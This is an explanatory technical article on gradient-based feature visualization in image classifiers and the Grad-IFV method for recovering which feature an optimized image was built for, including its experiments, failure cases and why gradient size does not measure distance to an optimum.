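# High-frequency noise and non-optimal inputs in gradient-based feature visualization

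## What are feature visualization and its inversion?

Feature visualization is a family of techniques for finding out what a trained neural network responds to. A network's weights are millions of numbers with no obvious meaning, so researchers pick one part of the network and generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Most of this work studies networks that classify photographs, because the result is then a picture that a person can look at. Inverse feature visualization starts from such a picture and works out which part of the network it was built to activate. Both use the gradient of the network's response with respect to the image, and both have problems because networks respond to fine-grained noise.

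### Activations, features and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. A classifier passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the last layer produces a score for every class ("gorilla", "traffic light"). Each number a layer computes is the *activation* of one *unit*, or neuron, for that image. Most of this literature studies convolutional networks, in which a layer slides the same small filter over the whole image, so many units compute the same thing at different positions. The units that share a filter form a *channel*, which researchers often summarise with one number, such as its average activation.

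A *feature* is a unit, a channel, or a weighted combination of several. Combinations are included because nobody has shown that single units are the natural pieces of a network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found random combinations of units just as meaningful as single ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also found that random combinations often look interpretable, but in their experience less often than single units. More recent work tends to get its features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split activations into separate concepts.

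For an image I, the activations of all the features under study form a vector, the *feature response* y(I). To visualize a combination of features, a researcher assigns each feature a weight and scales the vector of weights to length one. This scaled vector is the *target objective*, x. To visualize a single feature, the researcher sets its weight to 1 and the others to 0.

Now hold the network's weights fixed and nudge one pixel value. The activation a(I) changes a little, and the ratio of the two changes, for a very small nudge, is a partial derivative. The gradient ∇a(I) collects these derivatives, one for every number in the image. For the 227 × 227 colour images that Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) used in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, that makes 154,587 entries, and backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks, computes them all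 in one backward pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain the gradient as a linear approximation. For a small change δ,

a(I + δ) ≈ a(I) + ∇a(I) · δ

The approximation holds only close to I.

Gradient ascent uses it to improve the image a little at a time:

I ← I + η ∇a(I)

The step size η is a small positive number. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method, which starts from random pixel values, then repeatedly computes the gradient and takes the step. Training a network works in much the same way, except that it changes the weights and keeps the images fixed.

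In a toy example, an "image" has two pixels, p and q, and a unit has activation 4 − (p − 1)² − 2(q − 2)². At p = q = 0, the activation is −5 and the gradient is (2, 8). One step with η = 0.1 moves the image to (0.2, 0.8), where the activation is 0.48. Later steps get shorter as the image approaches (1, 2), where the activation is 4 and the gradient is zero, so the ascent stops.

An input with zero gradient is a *stationary point*. It is a local maximum if no nearby input gives a higher activation, and a global maximum if no input does. It can also be a minimum, or a saddle point, from which the activation rises in some directions and falls in others. The two-pixel unit has only one stationary point, but a unit deep inside a real network can have many. Gradient ascent cannot distinguish a local maximum from the global one.

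### The optimization problem

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under the name *activation maximization*, which is still in use as a synonym for feature visualization. They looked for

arg max a(I), subject to ‖I‖ = ρ

that is, for the image of fixed overall size ρ with the highest activation. The problem needs some limit of this sort. A unit in the first layer just adds up weighted pixel values, so its activation can grow forever if the pixels can.

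They trained small networks on handwritten digits or on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, they ran the ascent from nine random starts. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them, since gradient ascent isn't guaranteed to reach the same optimum from different starts. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, the ascent no longer settled on a single optimum. They suspected that the starts had agreed in the earlier cases because the data were simple.

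Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a large classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced the fixed size with a penalty and maximized S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is the score of the chosen class and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large pixel values. They used the raw score rather than the probability the network computes from it, because a class's probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall.

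A more general statement comes from Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*. Feature visualization looks for

arg max f(I), where f(I) = S(x, y(I))

and S now stands for any measure of how well the feature response matches the target objective x. The simplest choice is the inner product x · y(I), the weighted sum of the activations.

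### Why build an image when a dataset is at hand?

A simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the feature most. Erhan and colleagues saw difficulties with this. Someone has to decide how many photographs to keep and then work out what they have in common. Often only part of each photograph causes the activation, and there is no easy way to tell which part.

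Olah and colleagues add that dataset examples do not separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. If every dog in the dataset stands on grass, the images that activate a unit most strongly cannot show whether it detects dogs or grass. An optimized image starts from noise, so anything that appears in it is there because it raised the activation.

The images that activate a channel most strongly can also leave out some of what it responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel that responds mostly to dog faces. The nine image patches that activate it most contain no flowers, yet the channel also responds to flowers on a blanket, and the optimized images partly show this.

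Dataset examples have the advantage of variety. Olah and colleagues show an optimized image with eyes and downward curves, which might suggest that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description. The dataset photographs supported this description, since one of those that strongly activated the unit showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

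So people use both optimized images and dataset examples. In the human experiment of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which covers six current vision models, participants saw a synthetic visualization of each feature together with highly activating photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still describes much the same trade-off: a finite dataset may contain only weak examples of a feature, while optimization can produce images that activate it strongly but don't resemble anything in the real world.

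### Three tasks with similar names

Feature visualization starts with a feature and produces an image. Two other tasks have "inversion" or "inverse" in their names, and they are quite different from each other.

*Feature inversion* goes from activations to an image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, record all the activations Φ₀ that a photograph produces in some layer, put the photograph aside, and look for an image that reproduces them. They minimize

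‖Φ(I) − Φ₀‖² + λR(I)

where Φ(I) is the layer's activations for the candidate image and R is a penalty on unnatural-looking images. The aim is to learn how much of the photograph survives in the layer. The solution need not be unique: from the 1,000 numbers just before a classifier's final probabilities, they obtained five visibly different reconstructions that the network treats as practically the same image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, did the same job with a second network trained to produce the reconstruction, and recovered colours and rough outlines even from the class probabilities alone. Other names for this task are network inversion and code inversion.

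Reinbold and Westermann posed the problem of *inverse feature visualization*, which goes from an image to a feature. They start from an already optimized image and try to recover the target objective x.

At first sight this looks trivial, since one could run the image through the network and read off the most active features. But an image built for one feature usually activates many others too. Reinbold and Westermann give the example of an image of stripes that excites a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. Going by activations, the image represents both. Yet exchanging the stripes for crosses would excite the cross detector more, and no such improvement exists for the stripe detector. The image is therefore optimal for stripes only. This suggests looking for the x under which the image is already a stationary point, or as near to one as possible:

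arg min ‖∇f(I)‖², over all allowed x

Their algorithm for solving this is Grad-IFV, short for gradient-based inverse feature visualization.

| Task | Given | Sought | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | a target objective | an image | highest match between response and objective |
| Feature inversion | the activations of a photograph | an image | smallest difference in activations |
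| Inverse feature visualization | an optimized image | its target objective | smallest gradient at that image |

Only inverse feature visualization leaves the image alone.

### Images as sums of waves, and two meanings of "high frequency"

Every digital image is a sum of waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes, each with a certain spacing, direction, strength and offset. The *Fourier transform* computes the strength and offset of the wave at each spacing and direction. The inverse transform adds the waves back together and returns the original image exactly, so the Fourier transform describes the same image in different coordinates.

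An image can be described as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes, and a wave's *spatial frequency* measures how closely its stripes are spaced. Across an image 224 pixels wide, a slow wave might go from light to dark and back once, while the fastest flips at every pixel and completes 112 cycles. A uniformly grey image has only the zero frequency. Sharp edges, fur and printed text all need high frequencies, so not everything at high frequency is noise. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, whereas noise drawn independently for each pixel spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies on average. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, so it is also an image with its own mix of frequencies, and each step of gradient ascent adds that mix to the picture.

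"High frequency" has another meaning in the study of neural networks. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use it to describe a network's output that goes up and down quickly as the input changes. They call this kind of frequency "response frequency", but "input-space frequency" is a clearer name. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that researchers widely confuse the two meanings.

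Spatial frequency and input-space frequency are independent, as two toy units show. The first unit adds up the pixels on the white squares of a checkerboard with one-pixel squares and subtracts those on the black squares. It responds most to that checkerboard, which has the highest spatial frequency an image can have. But its output is a weighted sum that changes at a steady rate as the input changes, so its input-space frequency is low. The second unit receives only uniformly grey images of brightness b, between 0 and 1, and outputs sin(100b). None of these images has any spatial frequency above zero. Yet brightening the image by about 0.03, some 8 of the 255 steps on a normal display, can take the output from its highest value to its lowest.

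Rapid change in the output matters for neural networks' well-known vulnerability to *adversarial examples*. These are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network's output changes greatly, for instance from the right class to a wrong one. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013 and found that the same alteration could fool a second network trained on different data.

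### Two problems

Unconstrained gradient ascent mostly produces noise. Olah and colleagues found that the image fills with meaningless high-frequency patterns to which the network responds strongly, and that carefully tuning the step size does not prevent this. If the ascent runs long enough, some of what the unit actually detects tends to appear, but the patterns dominate. Yosinski and colleagues also list extreme pixel values and repeated small motifs with no overall structure. Both groups connect these images to adversarial examples. The images produce very high activation, which is the goal of the optimization, but a person looking at them learns little about how the network handles photographs.

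The other problem is with the inverse direction, which Reinbold and Westermann would like to use to compare networks. They would build an image for a feature in one network and then find which feature of another network it represents. An image that is optimal for one network will generally not be optimal for another, and they warn that it may not even be close while the objective remains so sensitive to high frequencies and noise. The gradient is then no longer near zero for the right feature, and its size is a poor guide to how far the image is from optimal. It measures how steeply the response rises at that image, so an image with a large gradient may be closer to a peak than one with a small gradient.

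## How can a gradient reveal which feature an image was made for?

Grad-IFV looks for the target objective with the smallest gradient at the finished image. Gradient ascent has brought the right objective's gradient close to zero there, while most wrong objectives still have a clearly nonzero gradient. The search is a standard matrix computation that takes about a second.

### Matching features across networks

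Reinbold and Westermann wanted to compare networks with each other. Reinbold's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Measures for Processing and Exploring Large-Scale Data Domains* (2022), describes two existing ways to do this. One is to show the same photographs to two networks and look for units whose activations rise and fall together, but this misses any unit that detects something absent from the photographs. The other is to visualize the features of both networks and match the pictures by eye. Researchers had done this with thousands of pictures and concluded that similar features form in different networks, but nobody had automated the matching.

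Inverse feature visualization was meant to identify the feature an image was made for. When it traces an image made for a feature in one network to a feature in another, the two features share a visualization and, if visualizations carry meaning, a concept. Reinbold and Westermann hoped to learn which features two networks trained on different datasets share, and whether the method could detect that a network's neurons had merely been reordered or rescaled.

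Gradient ascent from different random starts can produce different images for the same target, and two targets can produce the same image. Reinbold therefore treats the result of the ascent as a random image whose probability density depends on the target x, and defines the answer to the inverse problem as the x that makes the given image most likely. This density cannot practically be computed for a real network, so Grad-IFV uses the gradient as a substitute.

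### The objective and its gradient

Reinbold and Westermann measure how well a feature response y matches a target objective x by

S = x·y (x·y / ‖y‖)^k

The first factor is the weighted sum of activations. Since x has length one, the bracket is the cosine of the angle θ between x and y, which is 1 if the response points in the target direction and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The exponent k is a whole number that sets how much the angle counts. Suppose the target is x = (1, 0), and one image produces the response (10, 10) and another (9, 0). With k = 0, the angle has no effect, so the first image scores 10 and the second scores 9. With k = 2, the first image scores only 10 × ½ = 5, because it activates the unwanted feature as strongly as the target. The second image still scores 9.

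To find the gradient, write ȳ for y/‖y‖, the response scaled to length one, so that cos θ = x·ȳ. Making y longer without turning it does not change the angle, so only the part of x perpendicular to y appears in the derivative of the cosine:

∇ cos θ = (x − cos θ ȳ) / ‖y‖

The product rule then gives the derivative of S with respect to the activations:

∇S = (cos θ)^k x + k (cos θ)^k (x − cos θ ȳ) = (k+1) (cos θ)^k Z_k x

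where Z_k = Id − k/(k+1) ȳȳᵀ and Id is the identity matrix. Z_k does something simple. It leaves any vector perpendicular to y as it is, and it shrinks the part of a vector that lies along y to 1/(k+1) of its length. For k = 2 that is a third, and for k = 0 nothing changes.

The last step goes from activations to the input. The Jacobian Dy has one row for each feature and one column for each input variable, so each row is the gradient of one feature. By the chain rule,

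∇f = (k+1) (cos θ)^k xᵀ Z_k Dy

Apart from the number in front, x enters this formula linearly. That is what makes the inverse problem easy to solve.

For k ≥ 1, the number in front is zero whenever x is perpendicular to the feature response, which makes the whole gradient zero whatever the image looks like. With 512 features, these values of x fill a space of 511 dimensions. They are useless answers because the image is only a minimum or a saddle point for them, and gradient ascent doesn't settle at either. Reinbold and Westermann therefore drop the number in front and minimize the length of what remains.

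### A singular value problem

Write M for the matrix Z_k Dy. The task is now to find

arg min ‖xᵀM‖², over all x of length one

Without the condition on the length, x = 0 would always win.

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition. For M, this consists of perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … in the space of features (the left-singular vectors), matching perpendicular unit vectors in the space of inputs, and numbers 0 ≤ σ₁ ≤ σ₂ ≤ … (the singular values). Choosing x = v_j gives a gradient of length σ_j. Every other x is a mixture c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, in which the squares of the coefficients add up to one, and for it

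‖xᵀM‖² = c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + …

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values. An average can't be lower than its lowest entry, so the minimum is σ₁², and x = v₁ attains it. The vector −v₁ also attains it, so the method determines the target only up to sign.

A program therefore runs the image forward through the network once, runs one backward pass per feature to fill the Jacobian, and multiplies M by its own transpose. The product has one row and one column per feature, and its eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the answer. This method has no step size to tune and can't get stuck in a local optimum. For a layer with 512 features and images of 224 × 224 pixels, Reinbold and Westermann needed 17.3 seconds to build each image, 0.7 seconds to compute its Jacobian and 0.2 seconds for the rest.

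A toy case with k = 0 shows the method at work. The "image" v has two variables, and there are two features:

y₁ = −50 ‖v − p‖², with p = (0.1, 0)

y₂ = −0.5 ‖v − q‖², with q = (0, 5)

Feature 1 has a steep peak at p, and feature 2 has a gentle one at q. Their gradients at v are −100(v − p) and −(v − q). Gradient ascent on feature 1 produces an image exactly at v = p. The rows of the Jacobian there are (0, 0) and (−0.1, 5), so the gradient for a candidate x = (x₁, x₂) is x₂ · (−0.1, 5). Its length is about 5 |x₂|, which is zero only if x₂ = 0. The method therefore returns (1, 0), which correctly identifies feature 1.

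Grad-IFV also works for mixed targets, although no single row is zero any more. The maximum of 0.6 y₁ + 0.8 y₂ is at about (0.099, 0.066), where the gradient of feature 1 is about (0.13, −6.58) and the gradient of feature 2 is about (−0.10, 4.93). These gradients point in opposite directions, and 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second is zero, so the method recovers (0.6, 0.8). In general, Grad-IFV looks for the weights that make the features' gradients cancel.

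### Adjustments for real networks

GoogLeNet, the photograph classifier in the main experiment, computes over 3.1 million activations for one image, and a backward pass for each would take far too long. The method therefore covers one layer at a time and summarises each channel in a single number. In one layer Reinbold gives as an example, this reduces 100,352 units to 512 features.

He also found a problem with the obvious way to summarize a channel, which is to sum or average all of it. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. As it slides over the image, every pixel away from the border is multiplied by each of the filter's weights once, so all these pixels have the same coefficient in the total. The total therefore loses the pattern the filter detects, such as an edge, and the optimized image is a uniform colour except near the border. Reinbold and Westermann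 avoid this by applying max pooling, which keeps only the highest activation in each small neighbourhood, before they average. With this change, the first-layer images show edges and stripes.

Another difficulty is that pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. If a pixel reaches 1 and a higher value would still increase the objective, it stops there with a nonzero gradient, but the method relies on the gradient being zero. The solution is to optimize unbounded variables and pass each through a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The gradient with respect to the unbounded variables can then approach zero at the optimum.

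### Recovery in GoogLeNet

For the main experiment, Reinbold and Westermann used the 512 channels of GoogLeNet's inception4c layer and set k = 2. They built images for 300 target objectives, 150 of them single channels and 150 random mixtures of channels with no negative weights. They made some mixtures concentrate on a few channels and others spread over many, because a direction drawn uniformly at random in 512 dimensions almost never concentrates on a few features, and people usually visualize directions that do.

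To reach the optimum, they ran 3,000 steps of Adam on each image, followed by 500 steps of L-BFGS. Adam is a form of gradient ascent or descent that adapts its step sizes, while L-BFGS also estimates the curvature of the objective.

The error is the angle between the true and the recovered target, ignoring the sign. Grad-IFV was off by about 10° (a cosine similarity of about 0.98), with very few outliers. Using the image's feature response as the guess was off by about 45° (about 0.7), and the error varied a lot. The activations therefore contain information about the target, since two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but the gradients contain much more.

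A small angle does not prove that the image is optimal for the recovered target, so they tested this separately. They restarted the ascent from the finished image and ran 500 steps of Adam each for the recovered target, the true target, the feature response and a random vector. An image that is already optimal for a target should hardly change. They measured the change with SSIM, an index of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images.

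Almost all images changed little when re-optimized for the recovered target. They changed clearly more when re-optimized for the feature response, in many cases about as much as for a random vector, and the changes were mostly high-frequency patterns. Even re-optimizing for the true target did not give an SSIM of exactly 1. Restarting Adam clears the record of earlier gradients that it uses to adapt its steps, so it can leave an optimum where it had settled.

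This test is practical because it doesn't require knowing the true target. Someone with an image of unknown origin can invert it to estimate the target, re-optimize the image for that estimate, and discard the estimate if the image changes a lot.

### Objectives that fit every image

The method failed on the next network, a DenseNet that sorted 32 × 32 pixel images into ten classes. A DenseNet is a convolutional network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers. Reinbold and Westermann used the network's ten class scores as features. They also tested a second copy trained without images of class 4. In both cases, the recovered targets did not resemble the true ones.

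For the network with all ten classes, the problem was the vector (1, 1, …, 1), which weights all scores equally. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes, the scores (3, 1) and (8, 6) both give probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Letting the sum of the scores vary with the image therefore doesn't improve the probabilities, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages it. Reinbold and Westermann presume that this is why the ten gradients add up to almost zero at every image. Equal weights then always give a tiny gradient, so the method returns them whichever feature the image was made for.

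The other network had this false solution and one more. Its output for class 4 was a dead neuron, a unit whose activation no longer depends on the input. All the neuron's derivatives are zero, so every image passes the gradient test for class 4.

The singular vectors confirmed the diagnosis. In GoogLeNet, the true targets lay almost entirely along v₁. In the DenseNet with all classes, a significant part of the targets lay along v₂, and in the DenseNet without class 4, a significant part lay along v₃. In both DenseNets, the earlier singular vectors corresponded to false solutions.

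An objective that fits every image can't reveal which feature a particular image was made for, so one way to find false solutions is to look for objectives that many images share. Reinbold and Westermann took the Jacobians of 32 images. For each, they collected the left-singular vectors whose singular values were below a certain fraction of the largest one, then looked for directions common to the spaces these vectors span. Because of rounding errors, such spaces almost never intersect exactly, so the algorithm accepts directions up to 45° apart and uses one between them. Reinbold calls this tolerance "rather generous" and compensates for it by intersecting the spaces of many images. The *critical space* C consists of everything perpendicular to the common directions. Grad-IFV then has to choose an x for which Z_k x lies in C, which is again a singular value problem, but slightly smaller.

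For the full DenseNet, the algorithm found a nine-dimensional critical space; the direction it excludes is approximately the equal-weights vector. For the network without class 4, it found the same space and also an eight-dimensional one that excludes the dead neuron as well. Recovery worked well with the nine-dimensional space for the full network and with the eight-dimensional space for the network without class 4. When the algorithm finds several candidate spaces, a user can test them on images with known targets and keep the one that works best.

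The repair loses whatever part of the target lay in the excluded directions, and Reinbold and Westermann computed their errors after removing that part from the true targets too. The repair also makes the SSIM test less reliable. Some images changed a lot when re-optimized even though the recovered target was accurate, and all of these had a notable part of their target in the excluded directions. The objective evidently still depends a little on those directions, and discarding every result with a low SSIM throws away some good ones.

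### Dropping the cosine term

All of these results use k = 2. Reinbold and Westermann could change the number of features or how they summarised channels with little loss of accuracy as long as they kept the cosine term, but the method failed in the larger layers when they removed it (k = 0).

| Layer | Features | Error with k = 2 | Error with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, inception4c | 512 | about 10° | close to 90° for most targets |
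| DenseNet, dense3 | 342 | similar to GoogLeNet | 70° to 90° for almost all targets |
| SRNet, eighth residual block | 64 | up to 5° | below 20° |

Unlike the other networks, SRNet upscales images rather than classifying them. Its images represent three-dimensional geometry, so each pixel holds a surface direction, a depth and a mask value instead of a colour. The method still works on SRNet, which suggests that it doesn't depend on photographs or classes.

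The number of features seems to matter most. With only the first 160 channels of the DenseNet layer, the results for k = 0 were still clearly better than the feature response, and re-optimization left the images almost unchanged, with an SSIM of at least 0.89. Beyond 288 channels, almost all recovered targets were 70° or more from the true target. In GoogLeNet, the decline began at 96 channels and continued up to 256, after which most recovered targets were perpendicular to the true target.

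The mathematics explains part of this. With k = 0, each additional feature adds a row to the matrix M, which can lower the smallest singular value but never raise it. More gradients therefore make it easier to find a combination that nearly cancels. The true target's gradient is never exactly zero, because every optimization stops a little short of the optimum, so the method returns an accidental combination whenever one has a smaller gradient. A critical space can't remove these accidental combinations, because by then the true target is spread over many singular vectors instead of coming right after one or two false solutions.

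The cosine term helps in both directions, according to Reinbold and Westermann. It gives the ascent fewer ways to build an image, since a good image must also keep the other features' activations low. Z_k shrinks vectors along the feature response, which favours objectives near the response over those perpendicular to it. This helps only up to a point, because for very large k the answer is just the feature response.

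The method of summarising a channel also matters more when k = 0. With 80 channels of the DenseNet layer, max pooling followed by averaging gave nearly perfect recovery, but plain averaging and picking the centre unit of each channel both failed. With k = 2, all three methods worked.

This seriously limits practical use. Neither Erhan and colleagues nor Simonyan and colleagues used a cosine term, and an image built for a plain activation corresponds to k = 0, where Grad-IFV is unreliable on a whole layer of several hundred channels. Inverting an image also requires knowing which k its maker used, since Z_k depends on it.

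### Noisy images from the same network

Reinbold and Westermann used no image priors or random transformations, so their images were noisy. To test whether this noise spoiled the recovery, they generated images by gradient ascent in three ways: adjusting pixel values, adjusting the strengths of the waves that make up the image, and favouring low-frequency waves. The images looked notably different, but they recovered the target features equally well with all three methods in both GoogLeNet and DenseNet.

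The method depends only on whether the gradients cancel at an image, not on what the image looks like. Switching from pixels to waves is a change of coordinates, which multiplies the gradient by an invertible matrix. The new gradient is zero exactly when the original is zero, so an image that is a stationary point in one set of coordinates is also a stationary point in the other. The coordinates only influence which of the many stationary points the ascent reaches.

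Gradient ascent added the noise in these images because the noise raised this particular network's response, and it continued until hardly any change to any pixel would raise the response further. A noisy image at the optimum is therefore as good a starting point as a clean one for an inversion that uses the same network.

The image has to be at an optimum for the gradient to identify its target accurately, even when only one network is involved. For some of the DenseNet images, the ascent had not found a stable optimum. When Reinbold and Westermann re-optimized these images for their true targets, the SSIM fell below 0.7. Grad-IFV did not recover the targets of these images accurately.

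### Work since 2020

Nobody appears to have published an extension of Grad-IFV. Later research on "inversion" is mostly about feature inversion. *FeatInv* (2025), for example, takes the activations that a photograph produces near the end of a network and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create natural-looking images with similar activations.

The original paper remained a preprint without peer review. Reinbold reports in his dissertation that he and Westermann tried the comparison they had invented the method for. They built images with one network and inverted them with another. The results were unsatisfactory, even when both networks had learned the same task and the feature was a class score. They had expected at least the class scores to match. They then accepted that the method did not apply to real-world tasks and stopped trying to publish it.

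Student work followed, including the bachelor theses *Inverting Feature Visualization Using Image Priors* by Paul Hofbauer and *Robustness of Inverse Feature Visualization* by Yanki Kurtcan, which Reinbold lists on his Technical University of Munich page, *M.Sc. Christian Reinbold*. The dissertation mentions that student work added image priors and transformation robustness to the method, but gives no results. It also suggests trying networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which Reinbold had not done by 2022.

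He attributes the failure to the images probably not being near an optimum for the second network, a problem the 2020 paper had already warned about. Away from an optimum, a wrong feature can easily have a smaller gradient than the right one.

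## Why does the size of the gradient not show the distance to the optimum?

Reinbold and Westermann warn that the size of a gradient cannot, in general, show how far away an optimum is. They don't prove this, but small examples do.

Grad-IFV fails on the toy case from the previous section once the image moves a little. The method correctly returned feature 1 when the image was exactly at that feature's steep peak, p = (0.1, 0). The gentle peak of feature 2 is at q = (0, 5). If the image moves to v = (0, 0), the gradients of the two features, −100(v − p) and −(v − q), are (10, 0) and (0, 5).

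For a candidate x = (x₁, x₂), the combined gradient is (10x₁, 5x₂). The unit vector x = (0, 1) makes this gradient shortest, so Grad-IFV returns feature 2, although the image is 0.1 from the peak of feature 1 and 5 from the peak of feature 2.

The method's answer changes well before the image reaches the origin. At a distance s from p, the gradient of feature 1 has length 100s, while the gradient of feature 2 still has a length of about 5, so the two are equal at s ≈ 0.05. The method returns feature 1 closer to p, feature 2 further away, and a mixture in a narrow band in between. A displacement of 0.05 is therefore enough to make the method confuse a peak next to the image with one a hundred times further away.

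### Sharp peaks and flat peaks

Close to a smooth peak v*, the gradient is approximately

∇f(v) ≈ H (v − v*)

where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the objective curves. With a single variable, the slope is simply the curvature times the distance. A slope of 10 can come from a curvature of 100 at a distance of 0.1, as with feature 1 at the origin, or from a curvature of 1 at a distance of 10.

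When Grad-IFV compares gradients, it compares products of curvature and distance. Suppose the true target has curvature c₁, and a rival has curvature c₂ and a peak at distance d₂. The method then gives the right answer only while the image is within about c₂d₂/c₁ of the true peak. The sharper the target's peak, the smaller this distance is. This is a problem for feature visualization, because activations that change a lot in response to tiny pixel changes have sharp peaks.

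Curvature also usually differs between directions, and then the gradient doesn't point straight at the peak. For example, f = −½(100a² + b²) has its peak at a = b = 0. At (0.1, 5), the gradient is (−10, −5), which points mostly along a, although nearly all of the distance to the peak is along b.

### Constant gradients in ReLU networks

The Hessian formula requires a smooth peak. Many networks, including GoogLeNet and DenseNet, use *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Yu and Gao (2024) explain how this affects the gradient in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*. For a given image, each unit is either on or off. While this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed numbers, so its output is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Images with the same pattern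 form a region with flat sides. Yu and Gao draw a network with two inputs and three hidden units that divides the plane into five such regions. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of units, and the regions in a deep network are typically small.

Inside a region, the gradient is constant. For example, two ReLU units can compute −|v − 5|, which peaks at v = 5. The slope is 1 at both v = 0 and v = 4.99, then jumps to −1 just past the peak. Its size is the same at every distance from the peak, so it can't be used to estimate that distance, and a search for small gradients misses the peak. The cosine term and the sigmoid in Reinbold and Westermann's objective add some curvature inside each region, but the edges between regions remain.

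The gradient is also valid only up to the nearest edge of the image's current region. Beyond that edge, a different set of units is on, and the gradient can be quite different even after a very small step.

### Small gradients far from any peak

The gradient can be tiny even when the optimum is far away. One cause is the sigmoid that keeps Reinbold and Westermann's pixel values between 0 and 1. When the sigmoid's input v is 0, its derivative is 0.25. At v = 10, the pixel value is 0.99995 and the derivative is about 0.000045, some 5,500 times smaller. Suppose the objective would rise considerably if this nearly white pixel became black. The chain rule multiplies the objective's derivative with respect to the pixel value by 0.000045, so the pixel contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even though it is far from its best value. Grad-IFV then compares the features almost entirely by the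 pixels that have not saturated.

A ReLU unit that is off has a derivative of exactly zero. Unlike the dead neuron in the DenseNet, a healthy channel may be off for just one image, because nothing in that image resembles what the channel detects. Grad-IFV then treats the image as a perfect answer, and a critical space doesn't help, since other images do switch the channel on. This was evidently rare among the GoogLeNet channels that Reinbold and Westermann tested, where recovery worked without a critical space.

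### Changing the units

The length of a gradient depends on the scale used for pixel values. If they run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every distance becomes 255 times larger and every gradient 255 times smaller, even though the image, the network and the optimum are the same.

Rescaling only some of the variables can change which feature Grad-IFV returns. In the toy case, measuring the first variable in units one tenth as large moves p from (0.1, 0) to (1, 0) and leaves q at (0, 5). At the origin, the gradient of feature 1 changes from (10, 0) to (1, 0), while the gradient of feature 2 stays at (0, 5). Grad-IFV now returns feature 1, which happens to be correct. Preconditioning also rescales variables, to change the direction of gradient ascent.

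The same applies to the scale of the activations. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes every entry in the unit's row of the Jacobian ten times larger. At an exact optimum, neither kind of rescaling affects the test, because zero multiplied by ten is still zero. Away from an optimum, the choice of feature depends partly on arbitrary units. Reinbold and Westermann had hoped to compare networks whose neurons differ only in scale, and off-optimum images would spoil that comparison too.

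### More than one peak

A feature of a real classifier can also have many peaks, all at different distances from the image, so there may be no single "distance to the optimum".

A zero gradient also doesn't guarantee that a peak is near. The function cos v has zero slope at its troughs, which are as far from the nearest peak as any point can be. If an image happens to lie at a minimum of an unrelated feature, that feature passes the gradient test.

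### Bounds on the distance

With extra assumptions about the objective, a gradient does limit the distance. The strongest of the usual assumptions is *strong concavity*: everywhere between the image and the peak, the objective curves downwards in every direction, with a curvature of at least m and at most L. The distance d then satisfies

‖∇f(v)‖/L ≤ d ≤ ‖∇f(v)‖/m

The ratio L/m is the *condition number*, and the upper limit on the distance is L/m times the lower limit. For f = −½(100a² + b²), the condition number is 100. At (0.1, 5), the gradient has length 11.2, so the distance to the optimum is between 0.11 and 11.2. The actual distance is 5. Deciding between two features in this way would require that their ranges not overlap.

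A weaker assumption is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which dates from 1963. For a maximum of height f*, it requires a constant μ > 0 such that

½ ‖∇f(v)‖² ≥ μ (f* − f(v))

at every v. An image well below the maximum must therefore have a large gradient. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, show that under this condition gradient steps of size 1/L shrink the remaining gap in height by a factor of at least 1 − μ/L each time, even if the objective isn't concave. They also show that, when the gradient changes at a limited rate, the condition is equivalent to an *error bound*, a guarantee that the distance to the nearest optimum is at most some constant times the length of the gradient. The constant follows in two steps. The inequality implies that the gap in height is at least (μ/2)d²,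 and substituting this into the inequality gives d ≤ ‖∇f(v)‖/μ.

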